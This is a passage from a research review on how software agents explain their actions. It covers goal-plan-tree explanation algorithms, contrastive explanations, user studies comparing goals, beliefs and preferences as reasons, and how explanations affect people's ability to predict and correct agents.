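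The explanations still depend on how the programmer wrote the program. Harbers and colleagues point out that two programs can behave identically but produce different explanations, because a programmer can group the same actions under different goals. They also suggest giving an agent background beliefs that it always holds. These beliefs never change what the agent does, but they make its explanations more informative. Although such a belief is in the program, a user who hears it may think the agent checked something that could have turned out otherwise.

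### Six reasons for fetching a card

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives precise rules for collecting an agent's reasons. The rules work on a goal-plan tree, a diagram with the agent's main goal at the top, smaller goals below it and actions at the bottom. Some goals require all the items beneath them, either in a fixed order or in any order, while others require the agent to choose one. The running example is an agent that wants coffee:

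- **Get coffee** (choose one)
  - **Kitchen coffee**, if a staff card is available (in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one): its own, if it has one, or a colleague's, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - **Office coffee**, if Ann is in her office (in order): go there, get a pod, get the coffee
  - **Shop coffee**, if the agent has money (in order): go there, pay, get the coffee

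Suppose the agent fetched its own card, went to the kitchen and got coffee. Ann was out, but the agent had money and could have borrowed a colleague's card. A user asks, "Why did you get your own card?" The algorithm starts at that action and works up the tree, collecting three kinds of reason.

The algorithm takes desires from the goals above the action, leaving out any goal that only offers a choice, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee". For beliefs, it includes whatever had to be true for the agent to perform the action and any earlier ones, except conditions the agent had brought about itself. It also includes the conditions attached to the options the agent took and the failed conditions that ruled out other options. Whenever the agent passed over an available option, the algorithm adds a valuing, meaning that the agent preferred the option it took. This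 yields six factors.

| Factor | Why the algorithm includes it | Does it explain "why your own card rather than a colleague's?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desire: kitchen coffee | It is the goal above the action | No, either card would serve |
| Belief: it had its own card | The action requires it | Yes |
| Belief: a staff card was available | Kitchen coffee requires one | No, this is true of either card |
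| Belief: Ann was not in her office | Her absence ruled out office coffee | No |
| Valuing: its own card over a colleague's | Both were available | Yes |
| Valuing: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | Both were available | No |

The valuings need the most caution. In this version, the algorithm infers a preference for kitchen coffee, rather than looking up a stored one, from the fact that the agent could have gone to the shop and didn't. If the program had picked between the kitchen and the shop at random, the algorithm would still report a preference, and the explanation would be unfaithful even though every other factor in it was accurate.

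An earlier version, in *Why Bad Coffee?* by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, handles this better by labelling each option with its quality, cost and distance, and specifying which matters most. The agent can then explain that it chose the poorer kitchen coffee, although quality matters most to it, because the kitchen was cheaper and closer than the shop. A user could check a preference like this against the agent's next choice. The explanations can also mention failures, such as an unsuccessful attempt to get coffee from Ann's office, and links between steps, such as having to pay the shop to get the coffee.

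### Why your own card rather than a colleague's?

Most of these six reasons would puzzle someone who only wanted to know why the agent hadn't borrowed a card, so Winikoff uses the foil, the alternative the user had in mind, to filter them. The algorithm follows the paths from the two actions up the tree until they meet at "get a staff card". It drops anything above that point, because it applies equally to both cards. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, since a user who asks about this one has presumably accepted what came before. The two remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using that to borrowing one.

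Often the user asks "why?" without stating the foil. The algorithm then works out an answer for every action the agent could have started with instead, and keeps every factor that appears in at least one of those answers. In the coffee example, this brings back all six factors, because the user might have been wondering why the agent didn't walk to the shop. The shorter answer therefore requires knowing which alternative the user had in mind.

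Winikoff also tested the filter on 1,000 randomly generated trees, each with at least 20 nodes. Once full explanations exceeded about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stopped getting longer. So if the user names a foil, the explanation doesn't necessarily grow with the program.

Davies and Esfandiari's method looks for the event that ruled out the foil. If the owner asks why the robot ordered beer instead of taking one from the fridge (the foil), the software compares the two plans and finds that only the second requires beer in the fridge. It then searches the log for the last event that made this condition false before the robot decided, which was its discovery that the beer had run out. When several plans could have produced the foil, the software picks the one whose conditions most resemble those of the plan the robot followed. This is a guess about what the owner meant,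 so the answer may be irrelevant if the guess is wrong.

### Goals or beliefs?

The first user studies asked people to compare single reasons. Harbers and colleagues bring together three small ones. In the first, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy played through a simulated fire on a ship and explained twelve of the characters' actions in the way they thought would help trainees. They then chose the most helpful of four ready-made explanations for each action. In the second, 20 people with no firefighting experience chose the explanations that best helped them understand a leading firefighter's actions at a house fire. In the third, *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* by Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, 30 people who knew how to make pancakes rated explanations of a simulated cook's actions. The table compares the goal directly above each action with the belief directly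 above it.

| Type of action | Navy instructors: chose goal / belief | Firefighting novices: chose goal / belief | Pancake cooks: usefulness of goal / belief, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of several required actions, in any order | 33% / 13% | 25% / 50% | 3.2 / 2.5 |
| A step in a fixed sequence | 51% / 28% | 43% / 34% | 2.9 / 2.8 |
| A choice among alternatives | Not included | 8% / 85% | 3.0 / 2.4 |
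| Needed only under some condition | Not included | 2% / 97% | Not included |

Novices wanted a belief as the explanation for nearly every action that depended on a condition or a choice. If a firefighter does something only when a certain condition holds, that condition is the obvious explanation. Goals explain a choice among alternatives poorly, because all the alternatives serve the same goal. Harbers and colleagues give the example of an agent that says it is cycling to the shop because it wants to go to the shop. They suggest that the agent instead cite the goal one level up the tree, which is to buy ingredients. That is less circular, but it still doesn't explain why the agent cycled instead of driving.

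The pancake cooks gave goals higher average ratings than beliefs even for choices, so the type of action can't be the whole explanation. Harbers and colleagues suggest that familiarity made the difference. Beliefs are harder to infer than goals, and novices may have needed to hear about circumstances that experts could take for granted. This seems plausible, although the groups also judged different tasks in different ways. For actions that could come in any order, the navy instructors chose a still more general goal, two levels up, half the time, while the novices chose the belief half the time. The instructors were choosing what they thought would help trainees and the novices were choosing what helped themselves, so experts may not be good at guessing what beginners need to hear.

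None of these single reasons did especially well. The cooks' highest average rating in any category was 3.4, on a scale with a midpoint of 3, for explanations that named the next thing the cook would do. When the navy instructors wrote their own explanations, they used one element in 62 cases and two in 26. When the cooks picked elements from the goal tree, they chose 1.7 on average, often a goal and a belief together. Harbers and colleagues recommend combining a goal and a belief by default, and Broekens and colleagues likewise conclude that every action seems to need at least one element besides its goal.

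### Children and their parents

*Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017) compared 19 children with 19 adults, using a small humanoid robot that helps children manage type 1 diabetes. The robot described nine things it had done for a fictional boy called Jimmy, and offered a goal and a belief as explanations for each. For example, it had told Jimmy to take dextrose when his blood sugar was low. The belief was that Jimmy didn't yet know how to correct this, and the goal was to teach him how to cope.

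Both groups usually chose the goal, the median adult for seven of the nine actions and the median child for six. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). Kaptein and colleagues expected it because adults, more than children, want to know the aim of someone who is teaching them. But the adults were the children's parents, and all the actions concerned helping a child. Parents may have a different interest in a robot's goals than the child it is helping, so the result may reflect the participants' roles more than their ages.

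### The pull of preferences

Neither set of studies offered people valuings. Winikoff and colleagues report an evaluation that did, in which 109 people recruited online ranked five explanations of an agent's choice of coffee. People ranked two highest. One combined a valuing, such as "This is the best possible coffee available", with beliefs, such as that the agent lacked money. The other gave only a valuing, but a specific one that compared the coffee with the alternatives, such as better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. The explanation that only called the coffee the best available usually ranked last.

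Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, followed this up with SAM, an imaginary phone assistant that surprises its user, who usually walks or cycles, by buying a bus ticket home. The longest of five explanations gave two beliefs (no bicycle was available, and there was money for a ticket), a valuing (the bus was faster than walking, and speed probably mattered most to the user), a link (SAM had to buy a ticket so that the user could take the bus), and a desire (SAM wanted the user to be able to catch the bus). The other four left some of this out.

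People most preferred explanations that combined beliefs and valuings. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that they would prefer an explanation by about eleven. Including beliefs more than doubled the odds, and including a desire raised them by 72%, though the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant. Including a link cut the odds by 69%. These estimates are less precise than they look, because they come from five fixed explanations of a single event. Only one of the five contained a link, and it was also the longest, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link. Winikoff and Sidorenko raise this possibility and don't recommend dropping links yet.

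The scenario also suggests why the winning combination won. A surprised user might ask why SAM chose the bus instead of the bicycle, or instead of walking. The belief that no bicycle was available answers the first question and the valuing about speed answers the second, so the explanation needs both. SAM's desire to let the user catch the bus adds little for someone who has just seen it buy the ticket. People may therefore have been responding to how well each explanation addressed the alternatives, since this algorithm uses valuings to compare the available options. An experiment could separate the effect of valuings from the effect of comparison by including a preference that compares nothing. The earlier study included such a preference in its vague explanation about the best coffee, which people usually disliked.

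Winikoff and Sidorenko also conclude that an explanation with only one reason is too short. This fits the pairing that Harbers and colleagues recommend, but the navy instructors mostly gave one reason when they had to write the explanation themselves, perhaps because people find it easier to read a second reason than to write one.

### Does it depend on who is listening?

Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations* (2024), tested the pairing of goals and beliefs on a much larger scale. They asked 468 people in the UK to rate explanations of 28 actions by a household robot, such as preparing a meal. Each person saw seven explanations that gave a belief (it was close to a usual mealtime), seven that gave a goal, seven that gave both, and seven that only restated the action. People rated each explanation from 1 to 7,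 so the total for each kind could range from 7 to 49.

Explanations with both a goal and a belief had the highest median score, at 42. Beliefs alone scored 38, goals alone 36, and restatements 20. About 64% of participants scored the combination highest or joint highest. The difference between beliefs and goals was statistically significant only after Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's score for restatements, to remove a general tendency to rate explanations highly. But subtracting the same number from both of a person's scores can't change which is higher, so this result probably reflects the statistical test more than people's preferences.

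Participants' characteristics made less difference than the content of the explanation. People who liked the robot rated every explanation higher, even restatements, which contain no new information. Those who saw it as more rational gave higher ratings to explanations that cited goals, beliefs or both. Those who saw it as more autonomous rated explanations containing beliefs higher, but not those that gave only a goal, perhaps because a machine that only follows instructions can also have a goal. How much participants enjoyed hard thinking made no detectable difference.

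Results on cognitive style were mixed. Psychologists distinguish analytic thinkers, who focus on the main actor or object and its characteristics, from holistic thinkers, who pay more attention to context and relationships. A separate 2024 study by the same researchers, which also examined gender, education, and religious and political affiliation, reported that holistic thinkers preferred goals and analytic thinkers preferred beliefs. One might expect the reverse, since beliefs usually describe the context. In the larger experiment, people who explain behaviour by the interaction of actor and situation, a holistic trait, instead gave higher ratings to the combination. The effect was small. A one-point increase on the measure of this trait predicted a 0.64-point increase in a score with a 42-point range.

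A designer could probably help most users more by including both a goal and a belief in an explanation than by tailoring explanations to personality. The evidence on social background is harder to generalise because, as Kopecka and colleagues caution, people outside the UK may differ in cognitive style and in what they expect of robots. Their participants also rated how useful an explanation seemed without having to use one.

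### Contrastive answers against full ones, and against none

Winikoff's 2026 experiment compared full and contrastive explanations. It also included a group that received no explanation, which earlier studies of preference had lacked. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. After every scenario they rated their trust in the system and whether it had done what it should. At the end, everyone saw the full and contrastive explanations side by side and chose between them. Winikoff collected 161 responses and analysed 104, leaving out 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 who gave inconsistent answers about trust. The second exclusion is a little awkward because trust was one of the main outcomes.

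Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Elsewhere, the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but contrastive explanations score higher either way. In two of the pancake scenarios, contrastive explanations also made people more confident that the robot had acted correctly.

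However, people did not consistently prefer the contrastive explanations, so an explanation can increase trust without being the one people would pick. They favoured the contrastive version in the first two scenarios and the full version in the next two, and had no clear preference in the last two. The groups that read only one kind also rated the two kinds similarly for quality and level of detail.

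Neither kind of explanation raised trust significantly above the level people reported with no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who received full explanations were significantly less likely to believe that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. Kaptein reports in *Explaining Robot Behaviour* that, in later work on the diabetes robot, children sometimes followed its suggestions more often when it didn't explain them. Winikoff mentions one proposed reason, that the explanations told people things they already knew.

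The wording of Winikoff's scenarios supports this. When the pancake robot took ingredients from the cupboard, its full explanation included the facts that it had not yet collected the ingredients and that it wanted to make pancakes. Few readers can have doubted either. None of the full explanations contained a valuing, although valuings were the most popular component in the earlier studies. In both scenarios where the drone was delivering supplies, the full explanation mentioned a task to *guide* the first responder, which the responder had not requested. A reader who noticed would have had some reason to trust the drone less. The experiment is good evidence that an explanation can do harm, but a full explanation with better contents might have done less harm.

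### Choosing the right contrast

The two scenarios in which people favoured full explanations show how a contrastive one can fail. In the third scenario, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. That answers someone who expected it to toss the pancake. Someone who wondered why it was flipping the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was ready, but the filter had removed that information. Winikoff gives this mismatch as a plausible reason for the result.

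The fourth scenario looks even clearer. The drone had agreed to guide a responder, but its battery was low and it moved towards a charging station. Its contrastive explanation was that it moved towards the station instead of charging because it was not there yet. This is true and follows from the rules, but most people would want to know why the drone wasn't on its way to the responder. The full explanation mentioned the low battery, which the contrastive one left out.

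The same consideration helps explain much of the earlier disagreement over whether people prefer goals or beliefs as reasons. A reason is useful when it rules out the alternative the listener had in mind and tells them something they couldn't have worked out themselves. Someone who doesn't know why firefighters do something may need to hear about the circumstances that called for it, while someone who makes pancakes every week already knows the circumstances and may care more about the cook's goal. Similarly, "no bicycle was available" explains the purchase of a bus ticket to a listener who usually cycles and is surprised by it, but not to one who never cycles. On this account, the results vary between scenarios because the scenarios change both what listeners know and what they expected.

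None of the studies tested this interpretation directly. Researchers did not ask participants what they had expected the agent to do and then give them an explanation that addressed that alternative. The studies also measured different things, including usefulness for learning, preference and trust, so some of the disagreement may come from the questions used. If the interpretation is right, the preference for full explanations in the pancake and drone scenarios should shrink or disappear when people can name their own foil.

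For the hotel agent, "I wanted to find you a room in Lisbon" is a true reason explanation, but it wouldn't help the user. "The dates were provisional" is better, but it doesn't explain the price. A user who expected the 140-euro room also needs to know that the agent preferred a refundable room to a cheaper one. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil, which would be easy to build into a conversation. This works less well when people are surprised without having expected anything in particular, as they might be if an agent sent forty emails overnight. They may need a full explanation before they know which contrast to ask about.

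## Do goal-based or feature-based explanations help people predict an agent?

To test whether an explanation helps people predict an agent, researchers explain some of the agent's actions, present a new situation, and count how often people correctly say what the agent will do. Ratings of explanations, such as those in the self-driving car study, can't replace this test because they measure people's opinions rather than whether their predictions are correct.

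### What each kind of explanation should predict

Knowing an agent's goal can help people predict what it will do next, because the goal can stay the same even when the next task looks very different. A user who learns that the hotel agent was trying to keep the dates open can guess that it will also buy a flexible train ticket and avoid a restaurant that charges for late cancellations. A list of the words that most influenced the hotel booking is less helpful, since those words may not appear in the next request.

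Knowing the mechanism is more useful when the agent does something that does not serve its goal. An example is the earlier case in which the word "provisional" pushes the agent towards refundable options wherever it appears. The table compares the predictions of a user who knows only the goal with those of a user who knows only about the word's effect.

| New request | Expectation of the user who knows the goal | Expectation of the user who knows about the word |
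| --- | --- | --- |
| A train ticket for a trip that "might slip by a day" | A flexible ticket | Nothing definite, since the word is missing |
| A hotel room for dates that are "no longer provisional" | The cheaper room | The refundable room |
| A hotel room with firm dates and a "provisional" budget | The cheaper room | The refundable room |

The user who knows about the word would be right about both hotel rooms. Knowing the mechanism also lets people predict failures. If the software passes only the first twenty search results to the agent, someone who knows this can predict that the agent will miss a better room in twenty-first place. They couldn't predict this from the agent's goals alone.

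These arguments concern what people could predict, which may differ from what they do predict. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, point out that researchers had often studied whether people take the intentional stance towards robots but had hardly tested whether doing so helps people predict them. The stance doesn't help with a thermostat, because saying that it wants the room at 73 degrees and knows that the room has gone cold adds nothing to an ordinary account of how it works. Dennett thinks a chess computer is different, because in practice people can predict its moves only by taking the intentional stance. For most users, who know little about its workings, an agent built on a language model is probably more like the chess computer.

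### How explanations shape expectations

Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, tested whether the kind of explanation people have in mind affects what they expect of new cases. In their first experiment, 252 people each read about an invented organism or artefact. One was the narp, a plant with a speckled pattern. A gene called XP2 produces the pattern, which attracts butterflies that help with pollination. Those who read about narps then wrote a sentence explaining why narps have the pattern, and could mention the gene, the butterflies or both.

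Next, participants read about two more speckled plants. Tomas had the same gene as narps, but their speckles served as camouflage. Laks had a different gene, but their speckles also attracted butterflies. Participants then learned another fact about narps, such as that their speckles were very dense, and rated from 1 to 9 how likely it was to be true of tomas and of laks.

People who had explained the pattern by its function rated the item with the same function about 0.9 points higher than people who had not. Explaining the pattern by its mechanism raised ratings for the item with the same mechanism by only about 0.3 points, which could have been chance. Everyone had read about both the gene and the butterflies, so people drew different conclusions from the same information.

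The second experiment, with 484 people, tested whether the explanation caused the difference. Lombrozo and Gwynne told some participants that narps are speckled because of the gene and others that they are speckled to attract butterflies. The average rating for items with the same function was 6.07 after a functional explanation and 5.69 after a mechanistic one. Ratings for items with the same mechanism were similar after either explanation.

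The effect was small, at 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. The questions also had no right answers because the plants were imaginary, so the experiments provide evidence that a functional explanation directs people's expectations, but not that it makes those expectations more accurate. Mechanisms may have had less effect partly because many involved made-up genes and compounds, which participants may not have felt they understood. Plants also have no reasons of their own, so the results may not apply in the same way to an agent's reasons.

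A comparable test for the hotel agent would need two more agents. One comes from a rival company and runs on a different model, but is also supposed to leave travellers free to change their plans. The other runs on the same model as the hotel agent but processes expense claims. A user told that the hotel agent wanted to keep the dates open should expect the rival's agent to choose flexible fares. A user told that training made the hotel agent cautious with other people's money has more reason to expect the expenses agent to query an unusual claim. If the results for plants and garments also apply to agents, the user told about the goal will be more likely to draw the matching conclusion.

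Participants who relied more on shared functions when generalising did not rely less on shared mechanisms, so people don't seem to have to choose between the two. But the explanations people receive can influence the ones they give. After Lombrozo and Gwynne supplied two explanations of one kind, either mechanistic or functional, participants gave more explanations of that kind for new items, even when they had moved from organisms to artefacts. An agent that always explains itself by its goals might therefore encourage users to think about goals even when it is malfunctioning.

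### Heat maps and reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to comparing goals with features. They built a simple strategy game for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, meaning that it learned from rewards by trial and error. The agent controlled a tank surrounded by four areas and had to attack something in one of them each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when its own side took damage.

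For every possible attack, the agent estimated how many points it would eventually earn. It made a separate estimate for each of six types of reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort, and added them together:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*₆(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the state of the game, *a* is an attack, and each term on the right is the expected number of future points of one type. The agent chose the attack with the highest total. Reward bars displayed the six terms for each attack, so people could see its expected gains and losses. The heat maps showed which objects most affected the estimates. To make the maps, the researchers altered one object at a time, for example by removing a tank or turning a small fort into a large one, and measured how much an estimate changed. Objects that caused bigger changes appeared brighter.

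The 124 participants had never taken an AI course. One group saw heat maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. Everyone watched the same 14 decisions. Before each decision, they clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and gave their reasons. They saw what the agent did, along with any explanation, only after predicting. To predict well, they had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions to a new one, much as a user of the hotel agent would.

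At the end, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers marked their descriptions. People who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither. Across the four groups, reward bars made a clear difference (p = 0.012), while the effect of heat maps was less certain (p = 0.086). The marking may have favoured the bars, because a quarter of the marks were for stating that the agent tried to maximise its score, and the bars showed the scores it expected.

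The bars also helped some people notice a flaw in the agent. It predicted heavy losses from attacking its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy, because it had sometimes hit friendly targets at random during training. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. Heat maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when its tank was about to be destroyed. Of the 15 people who noticed this, ten had seen the heat maps.

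Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. At four of the 14 decisions, at least three quarters of the people without any explanation predicted correctly, so explanations could improve accuracy only a little. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Some people with both explanations tried to take everything into account, while people with none predicted correctly using a simple rule, such as that the agent would attack the weakest enemy.

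The best evidence that reward bars help people predict the agent comes from three decisions involving enemy tanks. The agent ignored these tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, but most people expected it to defend a friendly city from them. People who had seen the bars predicted all three decisions more accurately. But at two of the three, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At one of them, only 19 people were right, and about 13 of those had seen the bars. Roughly half of all participants had, so nine or ten would be expected if the bars made no difference.

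The participants' comments suggest one reason the bars didn't help more. Many people who had seen them tried to predict the agent's next action by guessing which bars would be tallest, and people who had seen only the bars referred less often to the current state of the game. They had learned the agent's goals but may have paid too little attention to its circumstances. People who had seen bars also reported more mental effort than people who had seen only heat maps. Anderson and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent.

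### What people read into a highlighted feature

The researchers told participants that heat maps were like seeing where the AI's "eyeballs" fell. This comparison is an easy introduction, but it encourages people to treat a measurement of influence as a gaze and wonder what the agent was looking for.

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, explain why this leads to mistakes. Drawing on Malle's work, they argue that people understand behaviour through a chain in which something in the world affects how an actor sees the situation, and the actor then acts accordingly. A heat map shows only the start of this chain, the part of the input that mattered, and not how the system interpreted it. People therefore supply an interpretation themselves, usually what the input would have meant to them.

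One example is a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It labels "Best Mexican I've ever had!" positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican". One reader may conclude that the program responds to countries and expect it to treat "Indian" the same way, while another may conclude that it responds to types of food and expect the same of "fish". The highlighting is consistent with both interpretations, and each reader will discover a mistake only if the program does something unexpected. In another example, a program's decision depends on a pronoun such as "she". Readers are likely to suspect that gender influenced the decision, but the program may have used the pronoun to track which person the sentence was about.

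In each case, the reader has taken an influential feature to be the system's reason, though the system may never have had that reason. The reader's prediction can be wrong even when the heat map is entirely accurate. Most users who see "provisional dates" highlighted will probably make the same mistake about the hotel agent.

Reasons leave a different gap, because they may not show what the agent's beliefs were based on. Jacovi and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a cat a carnivore and explains, "because it has whiskers". The reader assumes that the program detected the whiskers in the picture, but it may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. It would then also label other animals photographed in long grass as carnivores. Similarly, the hotel agent might truthfully report that it thought the trip dates might change, and the user might assume that it got this from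 the request. If it actually got the idea from the user's history of cancelled trips, it will go on booking refundable rooms however firmly the user states the dates.

Jacovi and colleagues recommend explaining the whole chain, including what would have changed the outcome, and letting people test their understanding by asking about other cases. For the hotel agent, a full explanation might be: "You called the dates provisional, so I thought they might change and chose a room you could cancel. With firm dates, I would have booked the cheaper one." The user can check the last sentence by repeating the request with firm dates.

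Jacovi and colleagues based this advice on an analysis of examples and did not test it on users. The game experiment is a reason for caution, since people who were shown both what influenced the agent's decisions and its expected gains sometimes predicted worse than people who received no explanation. But the people shown both had to interpret 24 bars and several rows of heat maps at each decision, which is much harder than reading two sentences.

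### Knowing the goal but not what the agent perceives

People usually predict behaviour from a goal together with a belief, and they can get the belief wrong even when the goal is obvious. *Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) studied this with a humanoid robot whose only task was to point to the basket containing a ball. In the videos, someone drew a curtain in front of the robot and then moved the ball to the other basket. To predict where the robot would point, viewers had to decide whether it knew the ball had moved. The researchers tracked viewers' eyes to see which arm they looked at before the robot pointed.

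This is a version of the false-belief task, which psychologists developed to study how people reason about minds. The robot is mistaken about where the ball is, so an observer has to consider what the robot believes to predict where it will point. If the robot knew where the ball was, the observer could make the prediction just by looking at the ball.

When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 viewers who looked towards an arm expected the robot to point to the old basket, as a person would. When it was transparent, four of ten expected the old basket and six the new one. Viewers apparently assumed the robot could not see through cloth but were unsure whether it could see through clear plastic.

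The researchers then showed viewers robots that defied these assumptions. Some pointed correctly after the ball had moved behind an opaque curtain, and others failed to point correctly when the curtain was transparent. Only 26% of predictions were correct on the first trial. After viewers had seen the robot respond once, 64% were correct, rising to between 69% and 75% on the remaining three trials.

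Telling people what the robot could see had a less certain effect. Across three trials, 63% of predictions were correct among viewers who had read about the robot's abilities and 44% among those who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison included only 74 predictions because many viewers did not look towards either arm in time. The information did help significantly when the robot could see through an opaque curtain. These results don't show that descriptions are ineffective, though watching the robot just once seems to have been very effective.

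The hotel agent's user faces a similar problem. The user may know that the agent's goal is to keep the dates open but not whether it can read the user's calendar, open a link to the cancellation terms or understand text in a picture. If the terms appear only in a picture the agent cannot read, it may book a non-refundable room while still pursuing the goal it reported. A short list of what the agent read before booking might help the user predict this better than another sentence about its goals.

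### The same content in different formats

Differences in format can hide differences between goal-based and feature-based explanations, or be mistaken for them. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) shows how large the effects of format can be. In the study, 231 people saw the complete set of rules that a simulated self-driving car actually followed on a motorway. Each person saw the same rules in one of four formats: a decision tree (a branching diagram of yes-or-no questions), a plain paragraph, a simplified and better laid-out text, or a short computer program.

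Participants watched short clips of the car and predicted what it would do next, first without the rules and then with them. With the rules, people who had the tree correctly answered an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four questions than people who had either text. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. Format had no significant effect on trust.

The more experience people had with computer science, the worse the texts did compared with the tree and the program, both for prediction and for some of the ratings. A decision tree may therefore be the wrong choice for many hotel customers, even though it did best on average. It also works only when an agent's rules fit into a small diagram. This car's rules took three levels of questions, but nobody can write out a language model's behaviour that way.

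Changing the grammar of an explanation can have a similar effect on ratings. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) ran four experiments in which people saw an AI system's decisions with explanations, then predicted its decisions in new cases. One system judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. A causal explanation might be that John was over the limit because he had drunk a lot, and the matching counterfactual that he would have been under it if he had drunk less.

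*Features of Explainability* (Warren, 2022) reports a similar experiment with 127 people. Counterfactual explanations helped people predict the system's decisions better than no explanation did, but no better than causal explanations did. People were still more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. They also understood explanations that cited categories more easily than ones that cited quantities. If this applies to the hotel agent, users will understand "because the room was refundable" more easily than "because it cost only thirty euros more".

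The counterfactual and causal explanations both cited features of the case, such as how much John had drunk. The experiments therefore did not directly test goal-based explanations, and a system that only sorts people into "over" and "under" has no obvious goals to cite. The experiments do show that people can prefer one explanation to another without learning any more from it. People often believe they understand how a device works until they have to explain it, and a satisfying explanation may strengthen that belief.

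Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared more kinds of explanation, but they measured how well people answered questions with an agent's help, not how well they predicted the agent. They asked 286 people multiple-choice questions about short stories and showed them suggested answers from a virtual agent that was right 70% of the time. One group received no explanations, and the other seven received different kinds, including a sentence naming the most relevant feature, numerical scores for each feature, a counterfactual and a decision tree. People rated counterfactuals as significantly more explanatory than no explanation, and gave the lowest ratings to explanations that showed the probability of each answer. The number of questions they answered correctly did not differ significantly between groups.

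That number measures how well people answered with the agent's help, not how well they could predict its suggestions. Participants could learn little about the agent, because the researchers had written the explanations and told them that a different agent was helping with each question. None of the eight groups received an explanation that cited the agent's goals. The experiment adds to the evidence that ratings are a poor guide to performance, but it can't show which explanations make an agent more predictable.

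### What a fair comparison would need

Few experiments have directly compared how well goal-based and feature-based explanations help people predict an agent. The game experiment comes closest, but its reward bars were charts and its heat maps were pictures, so they differed in format as well as content. People who saw both also had four rows of heat maps to examine, while people who saw only heat maps had one. If a diagram and a paragraph with identical content can lead to such different predictions, any difference between the effects of the bars and the heat maps is hard to attribute to goals.

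The length of an explanation and the choice of test cases also affect how well people predict. A sentence about a goal is usually shorter than a full account of a mechanism, and people may do better with it only because they finish reading it. People who know the agent's goal should do well if every test case is an ordinary request that the agent handles sensibly, but knowledge of the mechanism becomes more valuable if the cases include misleading wording and missing search results. An experiment that used only one type of case could therefore make either explanation look better.

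An experiment with the hotel agent could be a fairer test. One group would read that the agent wanted to keep the dates open. A second group would read a sentence of the same length saying that the words "provisional dates" had the most influence on its choice. A third group would read both sentences, and a fourth would read neither. Everyone would then predict what the agent does when it books a train ticket, when the dates are "no longer provisional", and when a website hides its cancellation terms. If the theory is right, knowing the goal will help most with the train ticket. Knowing the feature will help with the altered wording, but only if people don't turn the feature back into a reason.

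If the agent is a language model, researchers can easily run it on each altered request, preferably several times, and compare what it does with what people predicted. But when the agent writes its own explanation, a reader who predicts wrongly may have misunderstood an accurate explanation or correctly understood a false one. To tell which, the researchers would also need to know what actually led the agent to make the booking.

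## Which explanations help people catch and correct an agent's mistakes?

Someone who can predict what an agent will do may still be unable to correct it. Correcting it requires noticing that something is wrong, finding the step where it went wrong, and knowing what to change. An explanation can help with one of these but not the others.

Suppose the hotel agent's user decides that the 170-euro booking was a mistake. This mistake is easy to notice because the price is on the confirmation, whereas a confirmation for the wrong week would look much like a correct one. It is harder to work out what to change, because several faults could have led to the same booking.

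| Fault | Explanation that points to it | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong goal or priority | "I put flexibility ahead of price." | Tell the agent that price comes first |
| False belief | "I assumed the dates might still change." | Tell it that the dates are firm |
| Missing tool or permission | "I couldn't open the cheaper hotel's page without a login." | Give it access |
| Faulty component | "The search tool returns only refundable rooms, whatever the filters." | Fix or replace the tool |

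The wrong correction can appear to work. If the agent falsely believed that the dates might change, telling it to put price first may produce a cheaper room this time, but the agent will still be wrong about the dates when it books the train. The explanation "I wanted you to be able to cancel without losing money" would be true whether the agent had the wrong priority or a false belief, so the user can't tell from a stated goal which of the two to correct.

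### Three studies of a computer-using agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser for its user. The agent displays summaries, screenshots and an execution trace, which records its actions and observations in order. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents.

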